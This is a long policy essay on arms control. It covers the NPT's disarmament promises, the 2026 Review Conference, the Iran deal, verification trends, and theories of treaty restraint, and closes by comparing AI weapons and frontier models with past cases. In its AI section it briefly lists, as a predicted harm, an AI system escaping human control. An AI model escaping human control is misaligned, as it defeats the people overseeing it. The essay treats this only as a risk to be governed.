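Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and requires negotiations rather than results. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain over this duty, but the court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether Britain had fulfilled it.

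The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to a little over 12,000 now. But the president of the UN General Assembly warns that the total is likely to grow, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* argues that none of the five recognised nuclear powers can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. Scheinman (2021) notes that some governments see slow disarmament as bad faith, while others blame it on poor relations between the major powers.

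Later promises were more specific, so it is easier to tell whether states kept them. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent as part of a package that included two other decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) describes the idea behind the package as "permanence with accountability". States without nuclear weapons gave up some leverage and wanted better ways to hold the nuclear powers to account in return.

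In 2000 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including bringing the 1996 treaty against nuclear tests into force and preserving a US-Russian treaty that limited missile defences. The US Senate had already rejected the test ban in 1999 and has never approved it. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had become permanent before the nuclear powers had to keep their promises, so the other members had little left to withhold unless they were willing to leave.

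### The 2026 Review Conference

Members normally review the treaty every five years. At the conference in New York in April and May 2026, the five nuclear powers accused each other of arms build-ups and secret tests. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that they still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists references to the urgency of disarmament and to no first use among the deletions. Negotiators also removed the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons permanently. The final text called for "constructive dialogue", which might help future talks. The United States also tried to delete support for the test ban, but most members defended it and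 it stayed in.

The conference ended without an agreed document, as in 2015 and 2022. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Members last agreed on a substantive document in 2010, so by the next conference, in 2031, they will have gone 21 years without one.

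Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure to agree on a document on a single regional issue, as at the previous two conferences. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the primary cause, but says the talks might have failed anyway over something else, such as the wording on North Korea or on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. In both accounts, the dispute that stopped the document was not about disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons disliked the weak text, but six of them, including Brazil and South Africa, said afterwards that many such states had shown considerable flexibility. The conference is therefore good evidence that the nuclear powers are backing away from their promises, but weak evidence that their retreat is what is damaging the treaty.

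### A ban without the nuclear powers

Some states that had lost patience with Article VI negotiated the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans possessing nuclear weapons, using or threatening to use them, and hosting another country's. It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it.

At the ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members adopted a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence, as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

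The states most dissatisfied with broken promises tightened their own obligations by joining the ban treaty, which suggests that broken promises do not weaken restraint. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. The ban treaty, whose text is reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, requires twelve months' notice and, like the landmine treaty, does not let a state leave while it is at war. Its members must also keep at least the nuclear inspections they had already accepted when it entered into force.

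These commitments required little change from most members, since few had any plans for nuclear weapons and many already belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones. States that rely on American protection have mostly stayed out. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the opponents. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records that other opponents argue the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far no member has used the ban as a reason to leave that treaty.

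### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine, along with many shorter-range ones. Ukraine held the weapons, but Moscow kept the missile launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. That December, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons or threatened to.

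Russia broke these promises when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with the full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States had not promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty like the one NATO members owe each other. Many Ukrainians still feel that all three countries let them down.

Another part of the bargain worked. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power reactors while Ukraine handed over warheads, so each side could stop if the other did. After the last warheads left in 1996, Ukraine had nothing to withhold if Russia broke its open-ended promise about borders.

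Russia's conduct may convince other countries that they should never give up the bomb for a promise, as the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned at the 2022 review conference. It is uncertain, though, that Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal, because it would have had to gain control of the missiles and pay to maintain them against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Its experience should worry a state that already has the bomb and is thinking of disarming, but very few states are in that position. A state without the bomb may learn mainly that it needs stronger allies. Finland and Sweden responded to the 2022 invasion by joining NATO.

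### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. President Obama made the deal a political commitment rather than a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

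President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran complied for another year and then exceeded the limits step by step. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Later that year the IAEA said that it no longer had an unbroken record of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran replied that the war had made inspections impossible, according to Arete News.

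This is the clearest case in which a powerful state dropped its side of a bargain and restraint then weakened, but it is less clear that a loss of trust was the reason. Once American sanctions returned, Iran was no longer receiving what it had bargained for, and it would have had reason to stop complying even if it had fully trusted the next American offer. Distrust also did not end diplomacy, since the two governments met in Switzerland in June 2026, with nuclear verification among the subjects. Iran had a poor record of its own. It had hidden nuclear work from inspectors before 2002, and at the 2026 Review Conference the American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator".

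The deal also shows that a government gets worse terms when it cannot bind its successors. Suppose a state promises $1 billion a year for twelve years, with elections after the fourth and eighth years. If each election has a one in three chance of producing a government that stops paying for good, the expected total is about $8.4 billion instead of $12 billion (4 + 4 × 2/3 + 4 × 4/9). The other side will then offer less restraint or ask for more of the money early. Ratifying a deal as a treaty helps only somewhat, since the United States left both its missile defence treaty and its intermediate-range missile treaty by giving notice, as their terms allowed.

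### Climate money and climate withdrawals

At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks the money, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so the donors met the goal two years late. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public money in 2022, and Oxfam, which counts only the value of the help to the recipient, estimated the real figure at most at about a third of the official one. The donors had never agreed on how much each of them owed, so nobody could show that any single government had broken the promise.

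American climate policy has changed with nearly every change of party in the White House:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Clinton administration signs the Kyoto Protocol but never sends it to the Senate |
| 2001 | President Bush rejects it |
| 2016 | President Obama joins the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote |
| 2020 | Withdrawal under President Trump takes effect |
| 2021 | President Biden rejoins |
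| 2026 | A second withdrawal under Trump takes effect, and he orders the country out of the 1992 climate convention as well |

After Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, no other country followed. Nicaragua and Syria, the last two holdouts from the original talks, joined that year. In September 2025, while the United States was withdrawing again, China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, of 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. China sells most of the world's solar panels, so it gains from a shift to clean energy whatever the United States does.

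Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so members can respond to broken promises by promising less, without leaving. Many developing countries make part of their targets conditional on foreign money, and India's delegate called the $300 billion finance goal set in 2024 an "optical illusion." But it is hard to know how often countries promise less because others broke their promises, since a government that had little intention of cutting emissions could set the same conditions and make the same complaint.

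Doubts about American credibility weakened the Paris Agreement before it was adopted. In the final hours of negotiations, the American delegation noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. A binding duty of that kind might have needed approval from the Senate, which would not have given it, so the other governments accepted the weaker word "should".

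### Does disarmament slow the spread of the bomb?

Nuclear weapons are the case in which researchers have most closely studied whether broken promises weaken restraint. The linkage hypothesis is the idea that disarmament by the nuclear powers helps stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* collects the arguments for and against this idea and compares them in five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology.

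Knopf's Belfer Center summary, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, describes several ways disarmament could affect proliferation. A nuclear power's weapons may lead a rival to build its own, as Indian elites often say of China's. States that feel cheated may refuse to help enforce the rules against a third country. Disarmament could also encourage proliferation if American cuts made allies doubt that the United States would protect them.

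Knopf finds the argument from fairness the strongest. States without the bomb are asked to accept new obligations, such as the more intrusive inspections of the Additional Protocol, while the nuclear powers have not fulfilled their old ones. Psychological research shows that people who feel unfairly treated can react strongly, and a government may withhold cooperation even though it does not want the bomb to spread. Knopf concludes that a real commitment to disarmament would probably help, but only modestly. Knopf's method can show which arguments are coherent, but it cannot measure the size of the effect.

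Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, statistically compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with other states' behaviour on nuclear weapons. After he accounted for security, economic and political factors, American nuclear posture explained little or none of that behaviour. An earlier overview by Gartzke and Kroenig also found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

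These findings count against the simple claim that fewer American warheads mean fewer nuclear states, but are less informative about broken promises. Knopf points out that states without the bomb care less about the number of warheads than about policies that suggest the nuclear powers mean to keep them for ever. A government could cut its arsenal by half and still break its word by refusing to ratify the test ban. The statistics are also weaker than 67 years of data would suggest, because every country faces the same American arsenal in any one year and much else changed over the period.

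Kroenig also points out in The Wilson Quarterly (2014) that states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty when American nuclear capacity was near its peak, so a large arsenal did not prevent a bargain. But Article VI was a new promise in 1968, so the timing is not evidence of how states react to a promise left unkept for decades.

Recent history is harder for supporters of linkage to explain. President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009 and signed New START with Russia in 2010. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* argues that these steps improved the mood at treaty meetings without changing what any government did. It notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, still unanimously endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty. Supporters can reply that a few years of better policy could hardly repair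 decades of distrust, but that reply makes their hypothesis difficult to test.

#### What survey experiments have tested

Most existing research has not tested whether people support restraint less when a powerful state breaks its promises. An experiment could test this by telling some people that a powerful state had kept its word and others that it had not, then comparing their support. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons instead showed 1,219 Americans different messages about the nuclear ban treaty and found that criticism from their own government increased opposition to it. A similar experiment in Japan found that about three quarters of the public wanted to join the treaty, and that the government's arguments did not turn them against it. Both studies measured how people react to their own leaders rather than to a foreign government's broken promise.

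In a 2014 study, the political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked people in the United States and 25 other countries how their governments should respond to countries that do too little about climate change. Few wanted their own country to limit fossil fuels only if others did the same. More supported economic sanctions and public shaming, especially against a country that was violating a treaty. They wanted to punish countries that broke their promises rather than give up restraint themselves. Governments may give up restraint more readily, and a small country can do little to punish the United States or China.

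### Why nearly everyone stays

After the 2026 Review Conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if the nuclear powers ignored their own. So far, nearly all the other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept theirs. The treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. It had already been working on a bomb for years, for reasons that had little to do with Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause.

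Agreement among the treaty's members has not followed progress on disarmament either. Members reached consensus at the 1985 conference, when arsenals were near their Cold War peak, because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate, according to Chatham House. They failed to reach consensus in 2015, 2022 and 2026, when the arsenals were far smaller.

In the earlier example's terms, *S* is large for most members. A country like Chile or Malaysia gains from the treaty if its neighbours don't acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not the United States disarms. Leaving would alarm those neighbours, invite sanctions and cut off the country's nuclear supplies, and few governments want the bomb anyway.

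American allies may care more about protection than disarmament. A US government advisory board, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said the most important reason many of them had gone without nuclear weapons was the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. The board had an interest in saying so, but a survey of foreign policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries is consistent with its claim. Support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose modestly when respondents read that the United States was threatening to abandon allies that spent too little on defence, and rose more when they read that it was withdrawing its troops. If so, credibility still matters a great deal, but these states care most about a promise that Article VI does not contain. A nuclear power might even weaken that promise by disarming quickly, although Knopf found that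 allies judge American assurances by the quality of the relationship rather than the size of the arsenal.

Membership is also a crude measure, because a dissatisfied state can stay in the treaty and refuse to do more. Most states, more than 140, have taken on new duties under the Additional Protocol despite the lack of disarmament. Brazil has not accepted it, and said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. Knopf's argument from fairness predicts this reaction. But Brazil also enriches uranium with centrifuges whose design it keeps secret, and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, so it would have had reason to refuse the Protocol's inspections anyway.

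## Does the technology or the politics decide?

In 1986 no treaty limited American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned them, and since it ended in 2019 the United States and Russia have been free to build them again. Such missiles are about as easy to photograph, count and tell apart from civilian equipment as they were in the 1980s. Their properties therefore cannot fully explain why states restrained them in one decade and not in another, and politics is the obvious alternative explanation.

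### The decline of verified agreements

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), looked for such changes in the historical record. They sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. At the highest level, inspectors have a right of access and can confirm what states report. At the next level, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, members can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight at all.

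States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026 with no successor ready, but inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, although silos and submarines were no harder to inspect than before.

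Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. New START is better evidence that politics matters than their overall count of agreements, which they produced at a two-day research event using loose categories. They define the highest level of verification as checks by an independent body, such as the IAEA, but include New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other. They also count only new agreements, so the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, which still operate, are missing from the counts for later decades.

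A treaty without inspections can also be a sign of good relations. The United States and Russia were on friendly terms in 2002 when they agreed to cut their warheads in the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions of its own. The lack of new verified agreements in the 2000s could reflect hostility, friendship, or states having already dealt with the weapons best suited to such agreements.

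### Can rivals with opposed aims agree on anything important?

Some analysts think politics decides almost everything. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia are building up their forces to replace it and so will refuse any limit that matters, however well designed the inspections. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain, for example, but has no use for them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg works, has repeated the argument that hostility must ease before arms control can make progress.

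Trachtenberg's main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. American officials hoped that if their own cities were undefended, the Soviet Union would not feel it needed a large offensive force. But the biggest Soviet build-up of missiles designed to hit American forces came after the treaty.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that rivals have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones. A state needs to believe that its rival also gains from the deal, but it does not need to trust the rival. Cheating has not always prevented later agreements. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and broke SALT II by developing a new missile. The superpowers still negotiated the INF Treaty, and did not deal with the violations until 1989.

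Governments do not have to want the same thing from a treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer shows that the ABM Treaty's American supporters used it to pursue disarmament, a stable balance and military advantage at the same time.

The sceptics may well be right about the prospects for the next few years, but their general claim is hard to test because they can dismiss an agreement between enemies as unimportant, or take an important one as proof that hostility had already eased. Egel and Vaynman describe the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations, but a sceptic can answer that Gorbachev had been softening Soviet policy for two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to explain. Washington and Moscow wrote it together during the Vietnam War, in which they backed opposite sides, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

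### Domestic upheaval as an opening

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers a political explanation for arms control between rivals. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, and argues that uncertainty caused by domestic politics made them possible. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests can make a rival less sure of its assumptions about a state, even if the rival does not think the state has become friendlier.

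Suppose State A has to decide how to deal with State B over a weapon. The options below are worth different amounts to A, compared with an open arms race:

- An informal understanding gives A 10 if B complies and costs A 20 if B cheats.
- An agreement in which each side reports on itself gives A 9 or costs it 8.
- An agreement with intrusive inspections gives A 5 or costs it 3, because inspectors catch cheating early but also expose A's secrets.

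The table shows what A can expect on average, depending on how likely it thinks B is to cheat.

| Chance that B cheats | Informal understanding | Self-reporting | Intrusive inspections | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.2 | 4.6 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | Self-reporting |
| 60% | −8.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | Intrusive inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −6.3 | −2.2 | Arms race |

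If A starts out trusting B, but its estimate of the chance that B will cheat rises from 5 to 30 percent, it wants a written agreement with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. If the estimate falls from 90 to 60 percent, A still thinks that B will probably cheat, but it will take a chance on an agreement, though only with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this risking. The weapon is the same in every row.

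The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. Each government had reason to wonder whether the other was changing. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, Republican losses in the midterm elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The treaty the two governments signed that December included on-site inspections, which Moscow had resisted for decades.

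In the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book, Vaynman (2014) also tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other factors. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel, and the 2015 Iran deal, which followed the election of a new Iranian president.

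Uncertainty alone does not explain the timing of the INF Treaty very well. The Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and neither change produced an agreement on these missiles. Gorbachev changed Soviet policy as well as American beliefs about it. In February 1987 he stopped making a missile deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile shield, the issue over which the Reykjavik summit had failed. Leaders change every few years and arms control agreements are rare, so most upheavals cannot lead to one. Vaynman's evidence is best read as showing that upheaval makes an agreement more likely.

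Fear may be another political cause. Weisiger argues that the danger of nuclear war did not become real to governments until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that nothing comparable has happened since. A new crisis might not help, because Russia could conclude from a nuclear scare over Ukraine that threats work and are worth keeping. The 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer raised Soviet fears of an attack, but it is not obvious that this made governments much more open to arms control.

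### Why good compliance can mean little

States that keep to a treaty might have behaved the same way without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem in response to scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts. Orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, not noticing that those orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect members to break. This is a selection effect, in which the cases available for study are unrepresentative because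 of how they came about.

Depth of cooperation is a better measure than compliance. Downs and colleagues use the term for how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if retaliation never ended, the countries could not sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

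Many arms treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT I froze long-range land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. SALT II allowed an increase of 40 percent in land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and of 50 to 70 percent in total nuclear weapons, which was close to what both sides had planned. The START treaty of 1991 went deeper, cutting launchers by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet system that built these weapons soon collapsed, so it may not have kept building them even without the treaty.

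They also argue that ambitious treaties need more enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty demanded a lot, and members broke it often. Two American aircraft carriers, for example, weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made the rules more demanding. Under the old system, an accused country could veto a ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made approval of retaliation nearly automatic.

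The scepticism of Downs and colleagues is less convincing for the Montreal Protocol. They cite research suggesting that it merely recorded cuts in CFCs that polluters were already willing to make. That may be true of the first limits. But China and India refused to join until other members created a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs, and most developing countries made their cuts after Downs and colleagues wrote.

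A treaty can also require little of states when they sign it but a great deal later, as the landmine ban did of Poland and the Baltic states. Comparing the treaty with what states were planning when they signed would not show this.

Arms cuts can also look deeper than they are. *Ratification Premium*, a study of how American presidents win support for treaties, finds that treaty cuts are partly offset by increases in weapons the treaty does not cover. For example, when President Obama needed Senate votes for New START, his administration promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads.

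### Attempts to measure what treaties achieve

Researchers have tried to account for selection statistically, most thoroughly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

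A simple comparison of a treaty's members and non-members can mislead badly. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want the bomb, and that ten of them join the treaty along with the 80 that don't want it. Then 11 percent of members want the bomb, compared with all non-members, even though the treaty has changed nobody's mind.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to avoid this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members.

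Matching works only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that there may be no definitive answer because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random. The study is good evidence that the treaty reduces proliferation, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

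The broadest assessment of treaties, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is more discouraging. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among 24,096 records. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies. According to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), only treaties on trade and finance generally achieved their aims. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make other treaties more effective, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues.

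These findings are a useful warning against assuming that treaties work, but they are a poor guide to arms control. Such evaluations usually need many countries and years of comparable data. A study of human rights can have both, but SALT I had only two members and no comparison group. Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave non-members a reason to change too, and any such change would make the treaty look less effective.

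### What the historical record cannot settle

There are too few cases to separate the influences on treaty restraint. Vaynman and Volpe's data set, the widest test of the technological explanation, has 29 episodes. A researcher might compare just five yes-or-no factors: whether a technology is easy to distinguish, whether armies use it widely, whether it is highly effective, whether the rivals are on good terms, and whether one of them has a new leader. These can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of episodes.

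Several causes also tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, satellites improved, the Soviet economy weakened, Moscow became less secretive and Gorbachev came to power. Any of these changes could have helped produce the INF Treaty, and there is no comparable case in which only one of them happened.

Hindsight adds to the problem, as it did with the lists and ratings described earlier. Maurer also notes that historians have few papers from the Soviet side, and talks that governments considered but never began leave even fewer records. Nobody can therefore say what percentage of treaty restraint is due to technology, or reliably estimate how likely a particular technology is to come under a treaty.

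There may be no general answer to whether the technology or the politics matters more, because the effect of each depends on the other. Better relations make no difference if no workable inspection could cover the weapon, and easy inspection makes no difference if one side does not want a deal.

### How the two fit together

The most defensible view is that technology largely determines which deals are possible, and politics determines whether states make one. In the example of States A and B, technology affects what each option is worth, while politics changes how likely A thinks B is to cheat.

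With the original numbers, A prefers some deal to an arms race as long as it puts the chance that B will cheat below about 63 percent. If the weapon is kept among A's other military secrets, so that inspections lower A's payoff by another 3 whether or not B cheats, the threshold falls to about 53 percent, and intrusive inspections are never A's best choice. If the weapon also looks so much like civilian equipment that self-reporting is worthless, the threshold falls to about 33 percent, and only an informal understanding is worth having. In this example, restraint is still possible with a difficult technology, but the politics must be good enough for A to think B is much less likely to cheat.

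Some historical comparisons hold either the technology or the politics roughly constant. Washington and Moscow limited missiles in the same years that their anti-satellite talks failed, so the different outcomes were probably due to the weapons. With the INF missiles and New START, the weapons stayed much the same while the politics changed.

Technology and politics influence each other. Governments that want a treaty can make the technology easier to control. Egel and Vaynman describe how American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests, which changed both governments' views of what their instruments could verify. In turn, a weapon that is easy to hide gives rivals more reason to suspect each other.

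Biological weapons suggest that good relations between states may not be enough when a technology is hard to inspect. The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s, the decade with 17 new verified agreements, yet it failed. Politics played a part, since a new American administration rejected the draft, but its objections were about what inspectors would see, and what they would miss, in ordinary laboratories.

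## How artificial intelligence compares

Artificial intelligence covers too much for a single treaty to restrain, and people who want restraint seek two quite different limits. One is on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further action by a person. The other is on developing the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train on many thousands of specialised chips. A rule for one would do little to limit the other. A drone that recognises tanks can run a small program on a cheap chip, so a cap on giant data centres would not affect it.

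The table scores both on the properties that mattered in earlier cases, using evidence up to early December 2026. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a single unfavourable property can prevent an agreement.

| Property | Autonomous weapons | Most capable general models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm seen so far | Hinders restraint: few confirmed attacks | Hinders: the gravest harms are predictions |
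| Benefits | Hinders: armies at war want them now | Hinders: wide use, and large gains expected soon |
| Detectability of violations | Hinders: a software update is enough to cheat | Mixed: good for huge training runs, poor for small ones |
| Distinguishability | Hinders | Hinders, unless a limit covers civilian and military work alike |
| Concentration of chips and computing power | Hinders: cheap, common parts | Helps: few companies can make the chips |
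| Developing states' interests | Mostly helps: many want a ban | Mixed: most want access first |
| Credibility of the United States and China | Hinders | Hinders |

### Harm and benefits so far

Most of the harm people fear from autonomous weapons has not happened yet. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets. Activists say that armies have used such drones in a few conflicts but not yet widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

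Blinding lasers also had no victims when states banned them. But armies expected little from those lasers, whereas autonomy lets a drone find its target even after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. Both sides in Ukraine have lost many drones to jamming, so they have a strong reason to want autonomy.

General models have already helped criminals commit fraud and break into computers. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complains of cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. The harms that lead people to propose a treaty are much larger, such as terrorists making a biological weapon with a model's help or a system escaping human control. These are predictions, and nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause them. In the laboratory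 games described earlier, such uncertainty about a threshold usually destroyed cooperation.

Hundreds of millions of people use general AI models every week, and a cap on further training would leave those models in place. States would mainly lose future benefits, but this makes a cap easier to accept only to a limited extent, because many governments expect large gains from AI within a few years. By contrast, states gave up Antarctic minerals easily because any income was distant and doubtful. At Reykjavik, a dispute over a missile shield that did not yet exist prevented a deal. Companies have also spent heavily on data centres that will be profitable only if models keep improving, so they have a financial reason to oppose a cap, as factory owners do when a treaty threatens their investment.

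### The case that AI is out of a treaty's reach

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone", where arms control has its worst record. The argument has four steps:

1. States restrain a valuable weapon only if they can detect serious cheating.
2. Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, so detection requires intrusive inspections.
3. AI is spread through armed forces and the economy, so intrusive inspections would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.
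4. States refuse inspections that expose so much, and without them no agreement can satisfy both sides.

The claim is that treaty restraint is unlikely, not impossible. Vaynman and Volpe hold other factors equal and deny that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Satellites cannot photograph software, and military programmers use much the same tools as civilian ones. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire can look identical to one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update after inspectors leave. Use in combat provides some evidence, since people are probably not steering each drone if hundreds keep hitting moving targets under heavy jamming, but that evidence comes only after the violation has happened.

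Inspections would also be unusually dangerous for the inspected side. To confirm that a person must approve each attack, an inspector would have to examine the targeting software. Knowing how that software recognises a tank would help an adversary disguise its tanks.

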